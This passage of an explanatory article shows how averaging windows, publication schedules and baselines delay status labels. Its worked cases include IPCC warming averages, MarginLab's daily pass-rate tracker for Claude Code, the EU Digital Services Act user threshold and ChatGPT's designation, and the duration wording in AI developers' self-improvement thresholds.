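A longer window reduces the flips but increases the delay. When a high measurement arrives, the operator can't tell without more measurements whether it comes from bad luck or from a worse agent. A long window gives the new measurement little weight, which helps prevent a flip caused by bad luck but also delays the warning about a worse agent. For an agent exactly at the limit, halving the flips takes a window about four times as long, which also makes the delay about four times as long.

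To reduce either label flips or delay without increasing the other, the operator has to change something besides the window. With 1,600 requests a day instead of 400, the 7-day label of an agent at 4.6% flips about 8 times a year instead of 38, and the delay after a jump is still four measurements. This requires four times as much testing and doesn't help an agent exactly at the limit, whose label still flips 63 times a year. Detectors that accumulate evidence can also react sooner than a long rolling average with the same number of false alarms.

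### Delays outside the average

Averaging accounts for only part of the delay between a change in a system and a response to it. Someone also has to grade the test results, publish the status and decide what to do, and each step usually starts only after the previous one is finished.

Suppose the invented operator's human reviewers take three days to grade a test, the operator publishes its dashboard weekly, and the committee that can withdraw the agent meets every two weeks. If the true rate jumps from 3% to 7%, the 7-day average takes four days to cross the limit. Grading adds three days, and the waits for the next dashboard and the next meeting add an average of 3.5 and seven days, for a total of 17.5 days, compared with 29.5 for a 30-day window. If the true rate jumps to 20% instead, the 7-day average crosses the limit in one day, but the other steps still take 13.5. Once the window is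 short, this operator would save more time by holding an emergency meeting than by shortening the window further.

Publication can add far more than a few days to the delay. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a new model until some time after release and may skip some models entirely. A rolling average based on such a tracker would miss the newest systems even with a very short window.

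### The 20-year average in climate science

Climate scientists have faced an averaging delay of ten years. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The agreement doesn't specify how to measure this, but scientists generally take it to mean a long-term average, because natural events such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, make single years warmer or cooler.

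A one-year average would already have crossed the 1.5°C limit and changed the label. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, the global temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at about 1.43°C. The average for 2023 to 2025 was 1.48°C by WMO's figures, so a three-year average would not have crossed the limit by then.

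The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates the crossing of a warming level to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds that level. Observations can therefore confirm a crossing only ten years after that date, as the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *State of the Global Climate 2024* (2025) points out. A 10-year average would cut the delay to five years. Chris Hewitt, who directs WMO's climate services, said in Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?* that policymakers would probably not find it very helpful to learn of the crossing so late.

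The formula for steady growth estimates the resulting error well. With yearly data, a 20-year average lags by 9.5 years. *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026) cites a current rate of human-caused warming of 0.27°C per decade, so the average should be about 0.26°C too low. In 2022 the average of the last 20 years was 1.03°C, while methods designed to show the current level gave between 1.23°C and 1.31°C, which is 0.20°C to 0.28°C higher.

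These 2022 figures come from the supplement to a proposal for removing the delay, which Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching 1.5°C*, published in the journal *Nature*. They wanted a measure that shows a crossing immediately and still agrees with the IPCC's definition. Their *current global warming level* keeps the 20-year average but centres it on the end of the latest complete year, with ten years of observations before that date and ten years of forecasts or projections after it:

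$$C_t = \frac{1}{20}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{9} T^{\,observed}_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{10} T^{\,projected}_{t+j}\right)$$

Here $T$ is a year's temperature above the 1850–1900 average. Scientists can calculate $C_t$ as soon as year $t$ ends, and they can replace the projected temperatures with measured ones as they become available.

Half of the new average depends on climate models, so if the projected decade is 0.1°C too warm, the result is 0.05°C too high, which corresponds to about two years of warming at the current rate. Betts and colleagues' comparison suggests errors of roughly this size. The 20-year average of observations puts the crossing of 1.0°C in 2011, although nobody could confirm this until 2021. The new measure gives 2011 with one set of forecasts and 2014 with a set of projections. For 0.5°C, the observations give 1985 and the new measure gives 1988. An error of up to three years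 is much better than a ten-year wait, though the comparison covers only two past crossings.

For 2022, three emissions scenarios in the same set of projections gave nearly identical results of 1.23°C, 1.24°C and 1.25°C. The choice of models mattered more, since a WMO forecast gave 1.31°C. Methods without a projected decade, such as fitting a trend to past temperatures, gave 1.23°C to 1.26°C, so the proposal's main advantage may be that it matches the IPCC's definition rather than that it is more accurate. Betts and colleagues argue that if the definitions differed, the world could appear to reach 1.5°C earlier or later than projected for that reason alone.

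Researchers are still debating the models. Thorne and colleagues noted in a draft of their paper that some models behind the WMO forecasts have a high climate sensitivity, meaning they warm strongly in response to greenhouse gases. In the public comments on the draft, Leon Hermanson, who also co-wrote the proposal, replied that there was no evidence that the forecasts as a group ran too warm. He conceded that slow swings in Atlantic temperatures, which last 60 to 80 years in models, are unlikely to average out over a decade. Annika Högner and two co-authors added that emission scenarios are out of date by the time they appear. A large volcanic eruption could also cool the planet for several years, and no projection can predict when one will happen.

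WMO's report for 2024 includes the combination of an observed and a projected decade as one of three approaches, alongside fitted trends and estimates of human-caused warming. The three put warming in 2024 at between 1.34°C and 1.41°C, compared with an average of 1.25°C over the previous ten years. WMO also set up an expert team, which includes Betts, to choose a suitable measure. Thorne and colleagues, a group of more than 60 that also includes Betts, combine several methods and estimate long-term warming at 1.40°C (range 1.23°C to 1.58°C) at the end of 2024. They conclude that the world was unlikely to have passed 1.5°C by then.

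Delays in publication and decision-making affect climate policy too. At the COP28 summit in late 2023, governments noted warming of "about 1.1°C". Betts and colleagues say this figure was already out of date because it was the average for 2011–2020. The midpoint of that decade was almost eight years before the summit. Averaging accounts for five of those years, and assessment, publication and negotiation account for the other three.

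An AI tracker could also add projected values to its average, but the uncertainty would be larger. Projecting METR's time horizon six months ahead gives 2.6 times the current value with a doubling time of 131 days and 1.9 times with 197 days. Even with perfect projections, a 12-month average centred on today would be 19% too high for a quantity that doubles every four months, because the future values exceed the current one by more than the past values fall short of it. Averaging the logarithms removes this error. Projections are also of little use against sudden faults. On day 13 of the invented series, the agent's recent results would have supported a forecast of about 2% for the following week, but the faulty update arrived the next day.

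## What happened when trackers tested AI models every day

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the large AI developers, runs daily tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, and publishes a label based on the results. MarginLab counts solved programming tasks instead of harmful actions, but its label is subject to the same noise and delay as the invented operator's.

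### How MarginLab's tracker works

Every day, MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro. The full set has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. MarginLab chose its 50 tasks to reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers in training, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The company publishes the *pass rate*, which is the share of tasks the agent solves, for the latest day, the last 7 days and the last 30 days.

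The tracker runs the same program that customers use. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always installs the latest release. The pass rate can therefore fall because of a fault in the language model or in its *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and controls how much of the session stays in the model's input.

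MarginLab compares each pass rate with a baseline for the agent's normal performance and reports a "degradation" if the drop is statistically significant at p < 0.05. This means that if the true rate still equaled the baseline, chance would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. Because the label depends on a change in the pass rate, an agent with a poor but steady rate should not get it.

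With fewer runs, a drop must be larger to be significant. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives margins of about 13.8 percentage points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. If the baseline is exact and the runs are independent, the margin should be 1.96 standard errors, which at a pass rate of 54% is 13.8 points for 50 runs, 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400. The article doesn't explain why MarginLab's margins for 350 and 1,400 runs are tighter. If 1.96 standard errors is the right margin, those two would produce false alarms about 7% and 8% of the time instead of 5%.

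The daily label can detect only very large drops. With a baseline of 58%, or 29 tasks out of 50, the label changes only if the agent solves 22 or fewer. If the agent's true rate fell ten points to 48%, the label would change on only about one day in three.

### The alert of January 2026

In late January 2026, when Claude Code was using the model Opus 4.5, the tracker reported a degradation from its baseline pass rate of 58%. The 30-day rate of 54% was a statistically significant drop, but the latest day's rate of 50% was not. Someone posted the result on the forum Hacker News, and the discussion, which frontpage reproduces, drew several hundred comments from users, researchers and Anthropic staff.

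The daily result was unremarkable, because an agent with a true success rate of 58% solves 25 or fewer of 50 tasks on about one day in six.

The 30-day rate came from 655 runs, which is only about 13 days' worth at 50 a day. Its standard error was

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{655}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

so the drop of four points was about 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.04. If the rounded percentages are exact, the agent solved about 26 fewer tasks than the baseline implied, and two more solved tasks would have removed the label.

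One commenter objected that MarginLab seemed to calculate the uncertainty of only one of the two pass rates. The baseline also comes from a limited number of runs, so it has a standard error of its own, and the test should use the standard error of the difference:

$$SE_{diff} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{n_b} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{655}}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of runs behind the baseline. The table shows how the result depends on it.

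| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| baseline known exactly | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 1,400 | 2.4 points | 0.09 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 0.14 |
| 350 | 3.3 points | 0.22 |

The baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of tests, for the drop to remain significant, but Opus 4.5 had been available for only about two months. Another commenter asked why MarginLab's chosen level should count as a baseline. A third pointed out that the graph began on 8 January and wondered whether that had been an unusually good day.

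The formulas above may overstate the uncertainty in the tracker's comparison, because they treat each run as a fresh draw from a large pool, while the tracker seems to repeat the same 50 tasks every day. On a fixed set, differences in difficulty between tasks affect the baseline and the later results equally, so they cancel out in a comparison. If such differences make up half the variance, then with 655 runs behind the baseline, the standard error of the difference would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 points and the drop would be significant again. However, the label would then cover only those 50 tasks, less than 7% of the public set.

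The January result is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. It also came from one of three windows that MarginLab tests every day, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Whether a two-day fault could explain the drop

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that the harness had contained a fault, which Anthropic introduced on 26 January and removed on 28 January. A fault that short can account for only part of a 30-day average, so his reply does not fully confirm the alert.

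At most three daily tests, or 150 of the 655 runs, could have used the faulty version. For those runs alone to lower the average from 58% to 54%, they would have to account for all 26 missing successes. The pass rate on those three days would then have been about 40%. If one of them was the day at 50%, the other two would have averaged about 36%, far enough below the baseline to trigger the daily label.

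If the agent instead scored 50% on all three days, the fault caused 12 fewer successes and lowered the 30-day rate by 1.8 points, less than half of the drop. The remaining 505 runs would have had a pass rate of about 55%. Treating the 58% baseline as exact, the difference has a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain it.

The fault may therefore have pushed a borderline result past the margin without causing most of the drop. Thariq did not say how much harm it had done, and one user replied that Claude Code had become worse before 26 January. Thariq said that Anthropic had internal tests for such problems, but that harnesses were hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of work. The company had since added tests for this fault.

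Other commenters suspected that Anthropic was secretly using a cheaper version of the model at busy times. One commenter who doubted this argued that switching to a weaker model would make the pass rate alternate between two levels, and that MarginLab should also test a smaller Claude model to show the lower level. Another suggested adding an openly available model as a control. If the control's pass rate fell at the same time, the fault would probably be in the test. Neither comparison would distinguish a weaker model from a faulty harness, because the tracker measures the model and harness together.

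### More runs and what they would cost

Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench, the test that inspired SWE-Bench-Pro, thought much of the movement in the chart could come from its small sample. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The resulting 1,500 or 3,000 runs would reduce the daily margin from 13.8 points to 2.5 or 1.8. Several runs a day would also average out differences between busy and quiet hours.

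Press mentioned overloaded servers as one source of random variation. Another commenter replied that the tracker should measure this kind of degradation. Slowdowns from server load are noise if the label describes the model, but a label for the service that customers pay for should include worse results at busy times in the average. A third commenter wanted to treat a visible error message differently from a silent loss of quality, because a user who sees an error can try again later, while an automated test may count the task as failed.

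MarginLab's developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said the weekly figures were more sensitive. Cost was the obstacle to running more tasks. At Anthropic's usage-based prices, 50 tasks a day would cost about $100 to $150, so the tracker used a $200-a-month subscription. At $2 to $3 a task, Press's proposal would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

Press said developers of AI models sometimes give free credits to people who run popular tests. Other commenters worried that Anthropic could then recognise the account and give its requests special treatment. An ordinary subscription makes the account harder to recognise, but a company could still recognise 50 tasks that arrive every day.

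### Quality losses that Anthropic's own tests missed

MarginLab started its tracker in response to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which described three bugs in the systems that run its models. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three further problems in Claude Code and related products. The last column of the table gives the smallest drop that 50 runs a day would have had an 80% chance of detecting while the problem lasted, calculated assuming an exact baseline and a pass rate of about 56%.

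| Problem | Dates | Days | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | 3.6 points |
| A faulty setting corrupted some output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | 6.9 points |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 26 August to 4 September 2025 | 9 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | 3.4 points |
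| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | 5.1 points |
| An instruction made answers too short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | 9.8 points |

The dates are for the main affected models or the main fix, and some fixes came later. For example, Anthropic removed the compiler bug from the older model Opus 3 on 12 September and finished correcting request routing on every platform on 18 September.

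The first bug shows how an average can hide a serious problem for some users. At first, the bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests while the bug was active had at least one message misrouted.

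If 0.8% of test runs had gone to the wrong servers and all of them had failed, a pass rate of 58% would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Detecting a drop that small takes about 90,000 runs, or almost five years at 50 a day. In reality, many of the affected runs would have succeeded anyway because, as Anthropic notes, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the bugs. The symptoms differed between platforms and models, so the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic also admits that "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It promised tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, correctly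 configured server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server, however many times the company runs it.

Anthropic confirmed two of the bugs on its public status page on 9 September, five weeks after the first had begun (*Model output quality*, 2025). By then it had released fixes for both.

In the first of the 2026 cases, Anthropic's tests did show the change. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the results were slightly worse and the waits much shorter, which the company considered a good exchange. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting after five weeks. MarginLab also records running time and the amount of text the agent produces. These figures would probably have revealed such a change sooner than the pass rate, because they changed far more.

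The second problem affected only sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once when the user returned, but it did so again at every later step, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A benchmark that starts each task in a new session and never pauses would not trigger this bug, no matter how many times it ran.

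The third problem was a new instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no loss of quality, and released it on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. After users complained, the company ran broader tests with and without individual lines of the model's instructions. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the new instruction on 20 April.

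Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how uncertain the 3% figure was. If a company runs many tests, one of them may well show a drop by chance. But the drop appeared with both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

In both years users noticed problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints in spring 2026 reflected real problems, although the models themselves had not caused them. But complaints are noisy too. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer of another AI product wrote that experienced users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. The developer had sometimes announced a fix that had not reached users, and users had then praised the improvement. Anthropic says that in both years it could not at first distinguish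 the reports from normal variation in feedback.

### How many runs a three-point drop takes

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a drop that is real. To detect a drop of size $d$ at p < 0.05 with 80% power, against an exact baseline, a tracker needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

runs, where $p$ is the pass rate. The 1.96 is again the margin in standard errors, and the 0.84 adds enough distance for a real drop to reach it four times out of five. With a pass rate of 56% and a drop of three points, this gives

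$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2464}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}150$$

which takes 43 days at 50 runs a day. None of the six problems in the table lasted that long. If the baseline is an estimate from equally many runs, it takes about 4,300 runs for the baseline and another 4,300, or 86 days, after the drop.

The April instruction was live for four days. Fifty runs a day would have produced about 200 runs in that time, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so a drop of three points would have had only about one chance in seven of being significant. A 30-day average would have fallen by just 0.4 points, compared with a margin of about 2.5. (Anthropic may also have meant 3% of the pass rate, not three percentage points. At the tracker's 58% baseline this would be only 1.7 points and would take roughly three times as many runs to detect.)

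Unlike an outside tracker, a developer can test a new instruction before releasing it by running the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks, with thousands of runs at once. At $2 to $3 a run, 4,300 independent runs of each version would cost roughly $17,000 to $26,000, and using the same tasks for both would reduce the number needed. Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. If a change could reduce quality, it plans to release it to a few users first and wait before extending it to everyone.

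### What a new model does to the average

A rolling average that spans a model update mixes results from two systems. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports a baseline pass rate of about 54% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Each baseline is the median of the first 14 days after release. Brown sells a service that lets customers switch between models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that their quality changes.

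Fifteen days after such an update, the 30-day average is 59.5%, which is neither model's pass rate. The average can also hide a serious fault in the new model. Suppose the new model solves 65% of tasks for ten days, and then a faulty release lowers its pass rate to 55%. For the next 20 days, each new result of 55% replaces an old one of 54%. Apart from noise, the average rises from 57.7% to 58.3% over those 20 days, even though the pass rate has fallen by ten points.

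The baseline also causes problems. If the tracker kept the old model's 54%, the faulty new model would still score above it and never be labelled degraded. If the tracker switched to 65% on the day of the update, the 30-day average would still consist almost entirely of the old model's results, and the tracker would report a drop of about 11 points even though the agent had just improved.

MarginLab avoids these errors by suspending its degradation label after a model update while it collects a new baseline. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent without a status when faults are especially likely. In April 2026, Anthropic released the harmful instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7 and removed it four days later. If a tracker had used the first 14 days as its new baseline, that baseline would have included the whole episode. A loss of three points on four of those days would have lowered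 the baseline by 0.9 points and made later faults slightly harder to detect.

Chance can also make the baseline too high. With 50 runs a day for 14 days and a true rate of 65%, the baseline has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the baseline is 1.8 points too high, a tracker using a 30-day average has about a 31% chance of labelling an unchanged agent degraded on any given day after the window fills, compared with 2.5% for an exact baseline. More results do not reduce the error, because the tracker compares all of them with the same baseline, so it can last until the next model update.

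It is less clear what a tracker should do when only the harness changes. Claude Code is updated often, so even a week's average may cover several versions. If MarginLab set a new baseline after each release, its label would almost never be active. Any fault in a new release would also become part of the baseline, even though the tracker is meant to detect such faults.

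## AI rules that depend on a sustained level

MarginLab's label has no legal force. In the European Union, however, a six-month average helps decide which online services must follow the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content and other risks from these services. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that group. OpenAI and Anthropic have also set themselves thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, but these are much vaguer about how long the speed-up must last.

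### How the Digital Services Act uses a six-month average

Article 24 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least once every six months. The average must cover the past six months.

Article 33 sets the limit at 45 million users, about 10% of the EU's population. The European Commission must adjust the limit if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

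A service that reaches 45 million users becomes a "very large" platform or search engine only when the Commission designates it as one. The Commission can base this decision on the published average, a newer figure that it requests from the company, or any other information, so a company can't avoid designation by publishing nothing. The stricter obligations begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. They include assessing and reducing the service's risks to society and paying for independent annual audits.

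A service qualifies for designation with a single average of 45 million, but loses it only after staying below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. The obligations then continue for another four months. Article 33 does not specify whether the year starts with the months covered by the first low average or when that average is published. Stripchat, a pornographic platform, is the only service to have lost its designation so far. According to the European Commission, it was designated in December 2023 and lost that status in May 2025.

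If a company publishes every six months, consecutive published averages share no months, unlike the invented operator's overlapping 7-day averages, so one unusual month can affect only one published figure. However, a service can be over the limit for months before the next figure appears, unless the authorities ask for an update.

Suppose a service's monthly users jump from 40 million to 60 million. The six-month average passes the 45 million limit in the second month. If the jump comes one month before the end of a reporting period, that period's average is only 43.3 million, and the first published average above the limit is the one for the next six months. If monthly users later fall back to 40 million, the average drops below the limit in the fifth month. The strict rules stop applying only after the average has stayed below the limit for a year and another four months have passed, so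 they apply for at least 21 months after the fall.

### Why ChatGPT's designation took so long

OpenAI publishes its average for "ChatGPT search", the chatbot's online search features.

| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

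The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* describes an archived screenshot that contains the first figure. Search Engine Land and Travel Tomorrow quote OpenAI's statements for the next two periods. The fourth figure appeared on 27 April 2026, as Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The newest figure is on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

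The average to March 2025 was just below the limit of 45 million users, but the number of users was growing so fast that the latest months were probably above it. OpenAI has not published monthly figures, so the date when the service crossed the limit can only be estimated. The average grew by a factor of 2.9 in the following six months. If the number of users grew by a steady percentage, the rate was about 20% a month, which implies 25 million users in October 2024, 52 million in February 2025 and 62 million in March. If the service instead gained the same number of users each month, it passed the limit in January. In both cases, a six-month average recalculated every month would have passed the limit in April.

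| Stage | Approximate dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | January or February to April 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Waiting for the next published average | April to October 2025 | 6 months |
| Legal assessment and designation | October 2025 to 31 August 2026 | 10 months |
| Time to comply | September to December 2026 | 4 months |

Averaging by itself caused one of the shorter delays, but the delay grew because OpenAI published figures only twice a year. If the law had used the latest month instead of an average, the March 2025 figure would probably have been well above the limit of 45 million. The average was 3.7 million below the limit, so OpenAI did not publish a figure above it until October.

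Over the next ten months, the issue was classification rather than averaging. The Act's strictest rules apply only to online platforms and search engines, and officials had to decide whether ChatGPT was either. It can search the web, but it can also answer without searching. In October 2025, a Commission spokesman told reporters that language models could fall under the Act but needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. An unnamed Commission source later argued that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct users to a website on request. The same source told Agence Europe that the answer would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

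The Commission was still assessing the question when the 159 million figure appeared in April. In August it classified ChatGPT as a search engine. It reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts partly by searching the web and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Shein, an online shop that had opened its site to other sellers, fell into a clearer legal category. It reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. This rough comparison suggests that deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is accounts for about eight of the ten months. No change to the averaging window would have shortened this stage. By March 2026, even a 12-month average would have been about 140 million users, three times the limit.

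The Commission's list names the designated service as ChatGPT, but the 159.1 million users beside it are those of ChatGPT search. The count presumably leaves out anyone who used the chatbot without its search features. Because the count is already more than three times the limit, the missing users don't affect the designation, but they would matter to anyone estimating how many people use the chatbot. OpenAI warns that it calculated the average only to comply with the Act and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

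### When a counting error could decide the status

The Commission designated the gaming platform Roblox, which had 46.6 million users by its own count, on the same day as ChatGPT. If Roblox had overcounted its users by 3.6%, the correct figure would be below 45 million.

The formulas for sampling error in the earlier sections don't apply to a count of users, because the count is not a random sample. Its likely errors are duplicates, automated accounts and people who share an account. Prighter's *Recital 77*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of who counts as a user, permits counts that contain all three. Companies should, "where possible", count a person once even if that person reaches the service through several web addresses, but they need not track individuals to do so. They may exclude bots if they can, but they don't have to. Two companies with the same number of human users could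 therefore report different totals.

Errors like these tend to repeat every month, so averaging six months does not remove them. They can raise the count, as when a teenager has two accounts, or lower it, as when two siblings share one. Nothing suggests that Roblox's figure is wrong, but it is so close to the threshold that an ordinary difference in method could decide the company's status. A company whose count was too high in one half-year and correct afterwards could stay designated for more than a year because of the rule for ending a designation.

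For some services, the choice of whom to count matters far more than counting errors. The Commission's list gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users, barely over the limit, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside other sellers' goods. It reports 74.5 million monthly users for the whole shop but 26.8 million for other sellers' content, well below the limit. Zalando challenged its designation in court and lost in September 2025.

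The Commission can also use different figures for different purposes. It charges designated services an annual fee that depends partly on their number of users. For TikTok's 2023 fee, it relied on estimates from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The list of designated services mostly uses the services' own figures, and the Commission notes that using these figures does not mean it has approved the methods behind them. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, argues that recent court rulings should oblige the Commission to set a single method for all purposes. This would make the figures comparable, though the result for a service close to the limit would still depend on which method the Commission chose.

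### User numbers are not a measure of risk

The Act uses the number of users as a stand-in for risk because a failure on a large service can affect more people, but even a perfect count would not show how dangerous a service is. The Commission's 2025 report describes the threshold as based only on a service's reach and its resulting ability to cause harm across society.

The expected number of people harmed depends on the number of users and the rate of harm. Suppose service A has 46 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each month, while service B has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000. Service A harms 460 people a month and B harms 1,000, but only A is over the user limit. B would still have to follow the Act's general rules, but not carry out the extra risk assessments and audits.

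Regulators still have good reasons to use the number of users. They can obtain it before any harm has happened, and companies would probably dispute an official estimate of risk even more than a count of users. Designated companies must also assess their risks, so the user count doesn't have to measure risk by itself. The Commission's report concludes that the limit is "well calibrated" because it has captured many kinds of large service and worked quickly for fast-growing ones such as Shein. This is good evidence that the rule identifies large services, but it doesn't show that a service with 46 million users is riskier than one with 44 million.

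So a large AI service can be designated even if it has done nothing wrong, while an AI model that helps a few hundred people attack computer networks would never reach the limit. The developers' own thresholds concern what AI can do or cause.

### What "sustained" means in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's main rules for severe risks, defines two levels of risk, High and Critical, for several kinds of capability. One of these is AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The second, the lagging indicator, is to speed up OpenAI's own development enough that an improvement as large as that from one generation of models to the next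 happens "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the length of "several months" could determine when work stops.

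At five times the old pace, three months produce 15 months' worth of progress, and six months produce two and a half years' worth. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the rule, estimates that about three years' worth of progress would occur before a halt. At that pace, this would take a little over seven months, which is a fairly long reading of "several". The critique also objects that OpenAI does not define the required number of months or what counts as a generational improvement, and that no outside evaluators checked this category for GPT-5.5.

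The critique proposes halting development once METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. This would remove the waiting period and the need to define a generation, but the halt would then depend on how quickly someone can test a new model.

Anthropic's threshold is lower. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, was released in February 2026 and set the threshold for AI research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 in April. According to the extract from its note that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, the threshold refers to the rate at which capabilities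 improve.

The two readings can differ widely because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, doubling researchers' output would then speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the rate of progress would take four times the output.

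| | OpenAI's lagging indicator | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What has to speed up | Improvement from one generation of models to the next | Improvement in AI capabilities as a whole |
| Comparison period | 2024 | 2018–2024 |
| Required speed-up | 5 times | 2 times |
| Duration | "Several months", with no number | "A single year" in version 3.0 |

Anthropic's phrase "single year" could be a window, which would mean that progress has to stay twice as fast for twelve months. It could also express only a speed, with no minimum duration, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for ten minutes.

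Both thresholds also require AI to be the cause. If a company doubles its computing power and its models improve twice as fast, AI may have contributed nothing to the change. To separate the causes, an analyst has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August, after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that another version was in preparation.

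In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders also proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. A developer can measure a model's perplexity as soon as the model exists, so a perplexity threshold would need no waiting period. But perplexity, like the number of users, would only be a proxy for risk, because how well a model predicts text doesn't directly show what harm it can do.

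### How an unstated window changes the answer

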